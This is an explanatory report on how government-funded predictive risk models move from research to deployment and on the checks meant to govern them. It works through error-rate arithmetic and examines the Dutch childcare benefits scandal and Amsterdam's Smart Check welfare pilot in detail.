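# Governing government-funded AI prototypes before they reach deployment

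## How a government AI prototype moves from research to use

Governments use statistical models and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, which benefit claims to check and which young people to watch for signs of violence. Many of these systems are predictive risk models, which use past records to estimate how likely a person or case is to have a given outcome. An official then sees a score or warning flag beside a name. A person usually still makes the final decision, but the score may determine which cases officials examine closely and which they process quickly.

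A government AI prototype often begins as a research project or a small trial that a public body pays for. At that stage, it does not affect decisions about anyone's benefits or children. Deployment begins when an agency uses the system routinely in its decisions. Governing the prototype before then means setting who can approve or refuse each next step and what they must see first.

### The stages

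Projects usually move from research on past records to a prototype, then to a silent test on live cases, a pilot and finally deployment. Agencies skip some of these stages or combine two of them.

Research on past records costs little and does not affect the people in them. In early 2017, the human services department of Douglas County, Colorado, commissioned a university research center in New Zealand to explore whether a risk model could help staff sort child-welfare referrals, which are reports that a child may be in danger. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), the team's feasibility study scored referrals that staff had already dealt with. Researchers can compare scores for past cases with what later happened. The agency or a research funder usually pays for this work, and whoever controls the records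 makes the main decision. Outsiders learn of the work if the researchers publish it.

A prototype is a working version of a system that someone builds to find out whether the system could be used, and it does not yet affect decisions about people. Funding can come from many sources. *Four Ways to Ensure Ethical Experimentation with AI in the Public Sector* (Esposito, Gaudet and Leadholm, 2024) describes a tool for identifying families who qualify for benefits. The writers' employer, the technology contractor Nava, was developing it with funding from the Gates Foundation and Google.org, and planned to try it first with the specialists who help people apply. The decision to build a prototype can also be informal. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) follows a team that ran a national platform for citizens' proposals under a cooperation agreement, a contract by which a government body funds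 another public body, such as a university, to carry out a work plan. The plan did not include AI. The team proposed it and won endorsement for it outside the agreed deliverables, so a member of the public could not have learned about the AI work by reading the plan.

Many prototypes never get past the research stage. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) describes two in a large public school system, one of which took body measurements of young pupils from images. Both were technically promising but stalled for institutional reasons. The paper lists approval pathways, data-sharing protocols and school calendars among the obstacles. Stalling differs from refusal, in which someone with authority reviews the evidence and decides against the system.

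In a silent test, the system scores live cases as they arrive, but nobody who handles those cases sees the scores. The practice is best established in medicine, where *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a test in Britain's National Health Service in which the hospital hid the AI's output from radiologists and clinicians, and researchers reviewed it afterwards. Because nothing changed for patients, the local governance team could approve the test as a "service evaluation". Silent tests are useful because a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, as a researcher quoted in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use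 in medicine* put it. They cannot show how staff behave once they do see a score. The agency generally pays for the test and makes the decisions, and it has little occasion to tell people that it is scoring their cases.

A pilot is a trial limited in time or scale, and it may already affect real people. Some agencies expand access gradually. Esposito and colleagues report that the British government kept its chatbot for public information internal for three phases, then tried it on twelve people, then on 1,000. Child-welfare pilots can move faster. According to StateScoop, a news site on state technology, Idaho's health department planned to start piloting a risk model in January and launch it statewide in March, which is a short time to learn whether high scores preceded harm to children.

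Outside money matters a good deal for pilots. In May 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the US health department, offered $6 million for states, territories and tribes to pilot predictive analytics in child welfare (ACF, 2026). Its call for applications, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), set out ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 and required no local contribution. Nine of the winners were states or the District of Columbia, and the tenth was the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026). States can also start without a grant because, according to the reporter Sophia Fox-Sowell, open-ended federal funding covers half of certain state costs, including those of risk models.

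ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) makes the government's case for this spending, arguing that risk models are more accurate and consistent than the paper-style questionnaires most agencies rely on, and take far less staff time. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) raises the opposing concern that the models introduce their own bias and could be used for surveillance. In a pilot of this kind, the funder picks the sites and the agency's director decides how to use the scores. A grant notice makes the pilot public but need not inform families that a model has scored them.

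Deployment is where the agency's ordinary budget takes over, and where a director, a minister or a council may have to sign. Some idea of how often systems get that far comes from the US federal government's yearly list of its own AI uses. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, matched 1,332 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and compared their stages:

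| Stage in 2024 | Deployed in 2025 | Pilot in 2025 | Before pilot in 2025 | Retired by 2025 | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pilot | 75 | 51 | 269 | 128 | 20 | 543 |
| Pilot | 51 | 62 | 21 | 29 | 8 | 171 |

These uses include AI of every kind, and the matching misses any use that dropped off the list or changed too much to be matched, so the figures are only a rough guide to risk models. But agencies evidently do retire a number of systems before deployment.

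The public can also learn more about some systems once they are deployed. Das and colleagues found that in 2025 the list's questions about testing, monitoring and appeals applied only to deployed uses that the agency itself had classed as high-impact. An agency piloting a system on real people did not have to answer them. This gap is large because nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage are at the pilot stage or earlier, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

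### Universities, in-house analysts and vendors

A system reaches an agency by one of three routes, each with its own gatekeepers. One route is through university researchers working under a grant or commission. Their funder can attach conditions, and their university may require an ethics review. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of US federal grants named for the "notice of funding opportunity" that invites applications, points out that officials cannot set conditions on AI spending until they know what counts as AI.

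An agency's own analysts can build a model without buying anything, so purchasing rules don't apply. Such models seem to reach daily use less often than bought ones. Brookings found that among federal AI uses in the 2025 list, in-house and contracted work were about even before deployment, but contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses. It suggests that agencies may have become better at building for themselves, so newer projects are more often in-house, or that they may be able to make prototypes but not scale them up.

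Local governments most often get AI tools from vendors. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves. Formally, a city that wants software publishes a request for proposals, has staff score the bids, and negotiates a contract. The researchers concluded that cities acquired most AI tools in other ways. Employees put subscriptions on government purchasing cards or signed up for free services, companies or universities donated tools, and cities "piggybacked" on contracts that other governments had already signed. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities were already paying for.

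Purchasing-card purchases escape review because cities set a price below which staff may buy at their own discretion. One procurement director said the limits are meant to sort risk by dollar value. That is reasonable for office furniture but not for AI, since a cheap or free tool can do as much harm as an expensive one. Johnson and colleagues cite the predictive-policing technology that Palantir donated to New Orleans. An IT leader in one city said his department could barely see what other departments bought below the limit. Another city put even donations through a central review.

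Cities that bought AI through formal purchasing had to sign the contract before they could access the system behind the vendor's paywall, and several employees came to regret the terms once harms had surfaced. Vendors often withheld test results or details of their training data as trade secrets. Whether a city could then refuse to buy depended on its internal rules. In one city that required an AI review, an IT director asked a vendor for basic performance figures, was told they were "proprietary", and rejected the purchase. Reviewers elsewhere had no such power, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. These findings rest on employees' accounts, not a count of purchases. The researchers found the employees through personal contacts, mostly in large cities. Small towns have fewer specialists and are unlikely to do better.

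### What a risk model predicts

Analysts build a risk model from administrative records, the files an agency keeps as part of its work. They take several years of past cases and record what the agency knew when it had to decide on each one, such as earlier referrals or benefit history, and what happened later. They then use a statistical procedure to find the combination of facts that best predicts the later event, and check the result on cases they had set aside. For the first version of its screening tool, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, with 800 pieces of data available for each, according to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

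A model's target variable is the recorded event it predicts, which is nearly always a stand-in for what the agency wants to know. A child welfare agency wants to know which children will be abused, but its files record repeat calls to its hotline and removals of children from home, not abuse itself. The first version of Allegheny County's model predicted both events. The county later dropped repeat calls and kept removals, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

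Predicting removal is also a problem, because the agency and the courts decide who is removed. A model that predicts it well has partly learned whom they removed in the past, for good reasons or bad. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) see this as a general problem in government work, where agencies define the outcomes they care about poorly and inconsistently, and often collect the data poorly too.

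Defenders of the models answer that there is no practical alternative. Deaths and serious injuries are too rare to train on. FREOPP's *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* (2026), from a think tank that favors these tools, recommends training on outcomes common enough to measure reliably, then checking whether high scores also correlate with injuries and deaths that the model never trained on. That check is useful because it can show that the stand-in outcome tracks real harm to some degree, but it cannot rule out that the model also tracks something else, such as how closely the agency watches poor families.

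### Counting the errors

Suppose an agency scores 10,000 people, 400 of whom will later have the outcome it wants to predict. The base rate, the share of the whole group with the outcome, is 4%. The agency flags everyone who scores above a chosen threshold. It flags 200 people, and 80 of them turn out to have the outcome.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
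| Not flagged | 320 | 9,480 | 9,800 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged, which is 80 out of 400, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged, which is 120 out of 9,600, or 1.25%.

All three figures describe the same model, and a press release could use any of them. Three in every five flags are wrong, even though the false positive rate of 1.25% sounds excellent. People without the outcome outnumber those with it by 24 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. The model still finds ten times as many people with the outcome as random selection, which would find about eight in 200.

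Accuracy, the share of all people the model classifies correctly, is the least helpful number here. The model classifies 80 plus 9,480 people correctly, or 95.6%. A useless model that flagged nobody would score higher, at 96%, because it would be right about 9,600 people.

Lowering the threshold would miss fewer people but wrongly flag more. If the agency flagged 1,000 people and caught 200 of the 400, recall would rise to 50%, precision would fall to 20%, and 800 people would be wrongly flagged. Whether this is better depends on what happens to people who are flagged. An unneeded offer of help does little harm, but a fraud investigation can leave a family without its income. Esposito and colleagues similarly say that, with their benefits tool, wrongly telling people they do not qualify is much worse than wrongly telling them they do.

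Researchers often also report the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. When the outcome is rare, a model can have a high AUC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

Groups with different base rates run into a further difficulty. Split the 10,000 people into two groups of 5,000, with base rates of 6% and 2%, and let the model have the same precision (40%) and recall (20%) in both. In the first group it flags 150 people, 90 of them wrongly, out of 4,700 without the outcome: a false positive rate of 1.9%. In the second it flags 50, 30 of them wrongly, out of 4,900: 0.6%. An innocent person in the first group is three times as likely to get a flag. The arithmetic forces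 this, since

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate).

If a prototype has equal precision and recall across groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. An agency can equalize the false positive rates only by letting precision or recall differ. The base rates come from the records, so a group that neighbors and officials report more often will have a higher recorded base rate, whatever its true rate of harm.

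### Reviews, registers and four questions

Governments have a few ways to bring such facts out early. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of a system's likely effects on people, done before an agency uses the system. Canada's version calculates a score from the answers to a questionnaire. European and British data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment for risky processing of personal data. An algorithm register, or inventory, is a public list of the algorithmic systems a government uses or is testing.

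None of these stops a project unless someone has agreed beforehand what would count as failure. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI-Ready* (2024), a guide for US health and welfare agencies, gives its top mark only to proposals that define success and failure in advance and set the points at which someone will decide whether to continue.

Four questions therefore apply to any system of this kind. What was built, and what did it predict as a proxy for the outcome the agency cared about? Who could reject the system, and at which stage? What evidence did those people see before they decided, such as a test on old records, a silent test or a vendor's demonstration? What then happened to the system and to the people it had scored?

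## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a predictive risk model to choose which applications for childcare benefit its staff should check by hand. In those years and earlier, the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back money that many of them did not have, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model had gone into daily use without an impact assessment, and it discriminated by nationality. Strict repayment rules and manual fraud investigations also harmed parents, probably more of them than the model did.

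### A benefit paid in advance

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. Its purpose was to make day care affordable so that parents could combine work with raising children, according to a parliamentary inquiry's written answers to the lower house, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024). The poorest families could get back up to 96% of their costs and the richest a third. About 583,000 households received the benefit in 2020, according to the data protection regulator's investigation, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020).

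Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, pays parents in advance and works out the final amount later. Anyone who received too much must repay the difference. Amnesty International calculated that a single parent with two children and a full-time minimum-wage job could receive more than €3,000 a month. Poor families therefore received the largest advances and could run up the largest debts.

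The office also applied the law in an all-or-nothing way, so a parent who could not justify the whole claim could lose all of it. The parliamentary inquiry found that the office had reclaimed the full benefit over a wrong date of birth, an incorrect hourly rate, a missing signature, or a payment to the day-care provider that the parent could not prove. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, supported this approach until October 2019, when it reversed its earlier rulings.

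From 2011, the office was under political pressure to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Amnesty International says the tax authority had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as it could.

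### How the model worked

Employees of the benefits office built the "risk classification model" themselves in 2013. They began with a list of possible risk indicators and thousands of past applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister. They kept the indicators that helped tell the two apart. For example, a long distance between home and day care could raise an applicant's risk score, as could paying only a small share of the costs. Other indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner.

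The model was therefore trained to predict whether an official would find an error in an application. Such a finding is a poor proxy for fraud, especially where a missing signature counts as an error. After reviewers had dealt with the applications the model selected, staff added them to its training data. A group that the model flagged often would then supply many of the new examples of error. The office also reviewed some randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced this effect.

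Every month, before paying out, the office ran its draft decisions through the model, which gave each one a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Applications with low scores were approved automatically. Reviewers checked the highest-scoring ones, and the threshold for review depended on how many reviewers were available.

One employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that reviewers received the top 100 applications, but this cannot have been true of the whole period. The benefits office, now a separate agency called Dienst Toeslagen, selected about 26,000 childcare applications between April 2013 and November 2019, or some 325 a month, according to its own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The office also used the model to select about 67,000 housing benefit applications.

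One indicator recorded whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Not holding it raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. Someone with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and the model treated all foreign nationalities alike. The Ministerie van Financiën explained the indicator by citing the Bulgarian fraud and staff's experience that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

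In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality is relevant to eligibility for the benefit, because foreign applicants must live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, and the regulator concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information. The regulator also found that the office had broken the law by keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities without needing them and by searching for organized fraud by nationality. It fined the tax authority in December 2021.

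The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This claim is hard to accept, because lacking Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score.

Other indicators also pointed towards vulnerable families. The ministry found that people without Dutch nationality, single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. It attributed part of this to the benefit's design, since people on low incomes receive the largest amounts, but it could not rule out bias. An analysis in April 2022 found that another indicator, involving age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect.

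The official who reviewed a flagged application knew neither its score nor the reason for the flag. Hiding a score can be sensible, because a reviewer who sees 0.95 may assume the worst, but these reviewers still knew that the system had picked out the case as risky. They could not tell whether it had flagged the application because of an implausible number of hours or because the applicant was a foreigner with a low income.

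### From a score to a repayment demand

Suppose a single mother works full time at the minimum wage, has two children in day care and receives €3,000 a month in childcare benefit. In October, after nine payments, she reports that the children will attend for more hours.

The office's computer system drafts a decision to increase a single parent's childcare benefit, and the model scores the draft before the next payment. Her low income, many hours of care and lack of a partner are all common among high scorers, and the office sets the draft aside for review. She keeps receiving the old amount in the meantime. A new applicant would have received nothing during the review, which sometimes took months.

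The reviewer compares the parent's application with the legal requirements, sees a possible error and writes to ask for documents. Dienst Toeslagen examined 600 childcare applications that the model had selected and found that reviewers had sent such a letter in 448 cases. In 221 of those, the parent's reply was missing or incomplete, and reviewers sent a reminder in only 71. The sample contained set numbers of cases with each outcome, so these figures do not give exact shares of all cases. When reviewers sent no reminder, the office went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. It also lost documents that parents had sent.

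If the mother's day-care contract lacks a signature, the office can reclaim the €27,000 she has received and stop all further payments. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the selected applications, but the average recovery for childcare benefit was 45%, so a flag did not usually lead to full repayment.

If the reviewer also labels her a fraudster, she must repay the whole €27,000 at once. For a parent with that label, a debt above €3,000, or more than €10,000 in benefit in a year, automatically led to a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and nobody had to check what the parent had intended. Parents with this finding against them could not repay in instalments.

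Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Few made a formal challenge. The model selected nearly 93,000 childcare and housing applications, which led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals.

The debts sometimes reached tens of thousands of euros and pushed families into poverty, as the tax authority's former head told parliament's first inquiry (Uijlenbroek, 2020, *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*). Amnesty International also describes evictions, unemployment, mental illness and divorce. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had each received at least €30,000 in compensation. According to Amnesty International, about 70,000 children had received compensation. In April 2024 the second parliamentary inquiry said compensation was still going badly and causing a great deal of resentment and distrust.

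### Why no check stopped the model

Before launch, staff tested whether each indicator helped predict errors in past applications. These tests were the main evidence for putting the model into use, but managers could not learn from them which groups the model would flag most or how a flag would affect a family's income.

The deputy national ombudsman came closest to objecting early when he questioned the nationality indicator, among other things, in 2013. After the benefits office explained itself, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. That was a good reason to measure who was being flagged, but the office kept the indicator for another five years.

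A data protection impact assessment did not hold the model back either. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that requires one, only began to apply in May 2018, when the model was five years old. Even then, the office did not adopt an assessment until March 2021, eight months after it had formally abandoned the model. Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not carried out a human rights assessment either. It argues that a data protection assessment would have been too narrow anyway, because it covers the handling of personal data but not the social conditions in which an agency uses a system.

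The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had the power to intervene but received false information. In April 2017 someone alerted it that the benefits office might be using nationality to select parents for checks. When the regulator asked about this, the tax authority replied in July 2017 that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not select by nationality. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office admitted that this answer had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. For most of the time between these two statements, the model was still using the nationality indicator.

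Office staff evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money it brought in. The Ministry of Finance concedes that nobody gave enough thought to the model's purpose or overall results until late 2019. A high yield would have looked like success in those evaluations, although the harsh repayment rule could also have produced it.

Parents could not act as a check on the model because they did not know it existed. The GDPR was little help because, as Amnesty International points out, it gives people a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only when the decision is fully automated. Parents whom the model approved without human review therefore had that right, but those it sent to a reviewer did not.

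In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly put people into serious financial trouble. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh on 232 families. These warnings concerned debts and enforcement, so acting on them would not necessarily have exposed the model.

The office stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Its managers abandoned the model for good in July 2020 because they judged that it did not meet the GDPR's requirements. By then it had been in use for more than six years.

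### How much of the harm came from the model

The two parliamentary inquiries placed much of the blame elsewhere. The first published *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020) in December 2020. The committee blamed lawmakers and the courts as well as the benefits office, according to the summary in *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Ministeries van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2020). The second inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), listed bad choices in making and applying laws first among its conclusions.

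The dates support this view. Uijlenbroek told the first inquiry that many parents got into trouble between 2010 and 2015, and the model did not exist until 2013. The office used the model only for provisional payments. The year-end check, which could also lead to repayment, ran without it.

Numbers from Dienst Toeslagen support the same conclusion. The model selected more than 80,000 people for childcare or housing checks, and the compensation agency has recognized about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal. Since 19,000 parents had already received compensation by June 2021, the model must have selected fewer than a third of the recognized victims. The share is probably much smaller, because the agency has recognized more parents since then.

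The tax authority's manual fraud teams investigated many of the others. In 2013 the authority set up a team to find people who organized benefit fraud. The team often started from a suspect childcare provider, then looked for groups of parents with something in common. In one case, a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials needed only a database query for this, not a model. Amnesty International also reports that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

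The tax authority's blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), was a separate system that recorded suspicions of fraud. Ministers later admitted that the authority's risk selection, including its use of the FSV, had broken data protection rules. A person could come under suspicion through the blacklist, a manual investigation or the model, so removing only the model would have left the other two in place.

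Dienst Toeslagen also tested whether reviewers had treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. It compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that they had. Reviewers phoned someone about the case in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. In childcare cases with no complete reply, they sent reminders more often in the model's cases (71 of 221) than in the comparison group (14 of 197). They also more often marked people for special handling in future if the model had selected them, though this rarely led to further action.

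This result offers limited reassurance. The agency was studying its own conduct, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The housing comparison was unsuitable. The office had also classed the parents in the childcare comparison group as high risk, because their benefits were large. The study therefore suggests that both groups of parents got similar treatment, which could have been equally harsh. The researchers also did not examine whether the model's selections were justified.

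Reviewers changed 60% to 70% of the applications the model selected. If every change corrected a real error, the model's precision was at least 60%, which would be very high for a risk model. But some changes followed an unanswered letter or a lost document, and others a trivial mistake. Measuring the model's precision would require an independent check of those cases.

The model contributed to the harm most clearly by selecting who was checked. Because the number of checks depended on available staff, the office would probably have checked many people without the model, perhaps at random. The model directed those checks towards single parents, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. These families had the least money to live on during a delay, and an all-or-nothing repayment demand cost them the most.

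### The SyRI ruling and later reforms

Dutch authorities also used a similar system, the System Risk Indication (SyRI), which linked personal data from many government sources to predict who might commit tax or benefit fraud. They used it only in designated "problem neighbourhoods". Civil society groups took the state to court over SyRI, and in September 2019 the UN's expert on extreme poverty submitted a written brief supporting them and warning of the risks to human rights.

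On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, because the government had disclosed too little about how the system worked for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified. The ruling did not ban risk models in general, and it came too late to affect the benefits office's model, which had been out of use for three months. Campaigners could challenge SyRI because they knew about it, but the tax authority had not told the public about its own model.

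After the scandal, the benefits office began to develop a replacement for its old model that would choose between several responses to an unusual application. The Ministry of Finance said these could include personal help, a letter, a correction or a repayment demand. This wider range of responses addresses a weakness of the old model, which could only select people for a check, but it does not by itself prevent the office from singling out the same groups.

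The government also adopted a human rights assessment for algorithms and started work on a public algorithm register. In 2021 Amnesty International criticized the assessment and similar guidance for being voluntary. It called for binding assessments, a ban on using nationality or ethnicity in law enforcement risk scores, and independent oversight. In 2022 the next cabinet promised a dedicated regulator and legal checks of algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. Cities also learned from the scandal, and Amsterdam later tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications.

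Profiling continued, however. In May 2026 the Staatscommissie (2026), a state commission on discrimination, found that officials still often treated profiling as a technical choice, although the variables they picked could easily lead to discrimination. It also found that the same groups were repeatedly profiled. The commission judged people's legal protection inadequate and estimated that compensating victims could cost billions. NL Times (2026) reported that it had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling.

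## Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built and tested a predictive risk model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. The city was cautious after the national scandal over childcare benefits, so it chose a model that staff could inspect, carried out impact assessments, tested for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views. It then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and in November 2023 the city stopped the project.

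### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the city's investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. This can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organizations that the Pulitzer Center republished.

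Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. People who receive too much welfare have to repay the excess, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

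### How it scored an application

The model used 15 data points about each applicant, including earlier welfare applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also avoided postal codes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background.

They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor:

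total = baseline + contribution of factor 1 + … + contribution of factor 15

The training procedure takes one factor at a time and makes a small adjustment that reduces the model's remaining errors. After many rounds, each factor has its own curve, which shows how much any value raises or lowers the total. Some versions also include contributions from pairs of factors. A standard formula then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

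Suppose, using invented numbers, that the baseline is 0, an earlier application adds 0.5, several addresses add 0.3 and the applicant's assets subtract 0.4. The total of 0.4 gives a score of 0.60 and a flag. Without the addresses, the score would be 0.52 and the application would pass. An employee can therefore see which factors led to the flag, which reviewers of the childcare benefits model could not. But the curves do not show whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another, because a seemingly neutral factor may be more common in that group.

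The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a broader category than fraud. City officials admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The past cases were also unusual because more than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

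### Which errors to equalize

The team had to decide what equal treatment would mean. Lighthouse Reports shows how much depends on that choice with these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
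| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures conflict because the recorded base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants.

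Amsterdam chose the second measure, the false positive share. It counts wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in their group, including those who did need investigating. The city reasoned that a needless investigation does harm and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the last measure as too focused on the model's efficiency.

### Advice and objections

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Staff also completed a data protection impact assessment and a separate human rights impact assessment, according to *Researchworthiness*, the project's public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

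In the fall of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and their advocates. The council remained unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It wrote that only around 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone's personal data was "disproportionate". According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, members also called it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk and objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens without democratic control.

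The developers removed age and some other variables and carried on, which they were free to do because the council could only advise. The elected city council had even less say. Its members heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

### The first bias test and the reweighting

In May 2022, the city's analysts ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then looked again at the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. A flag counted as wrong if the investigators decided that the case did not need investigating.

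The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The analysts ran the same test on the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

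The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They corrected it by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. Nationality was not an input to the model, but factors common among non-Western applicants now raised scores less.

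On past data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened. Lighthouse Reports later found the disparity for parents, which the city had not checked for.

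Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants overall but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighborhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The result for parents suggests that his concern was justified.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, though Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model scored incoming applications, and its flags could now lead to real investigations. An enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating. If it was, a second employee investigated, and a third, from another department, decided on the benefit.

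The bias came back, but against different groups. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and applicants with children more often than those without.

| Who was flagging | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
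| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The model also failed in its main purpose of reducing the number of investigations. It mostly increased them, and the cases it flagged were worth investigating about as often as those caseworkers had flagged.

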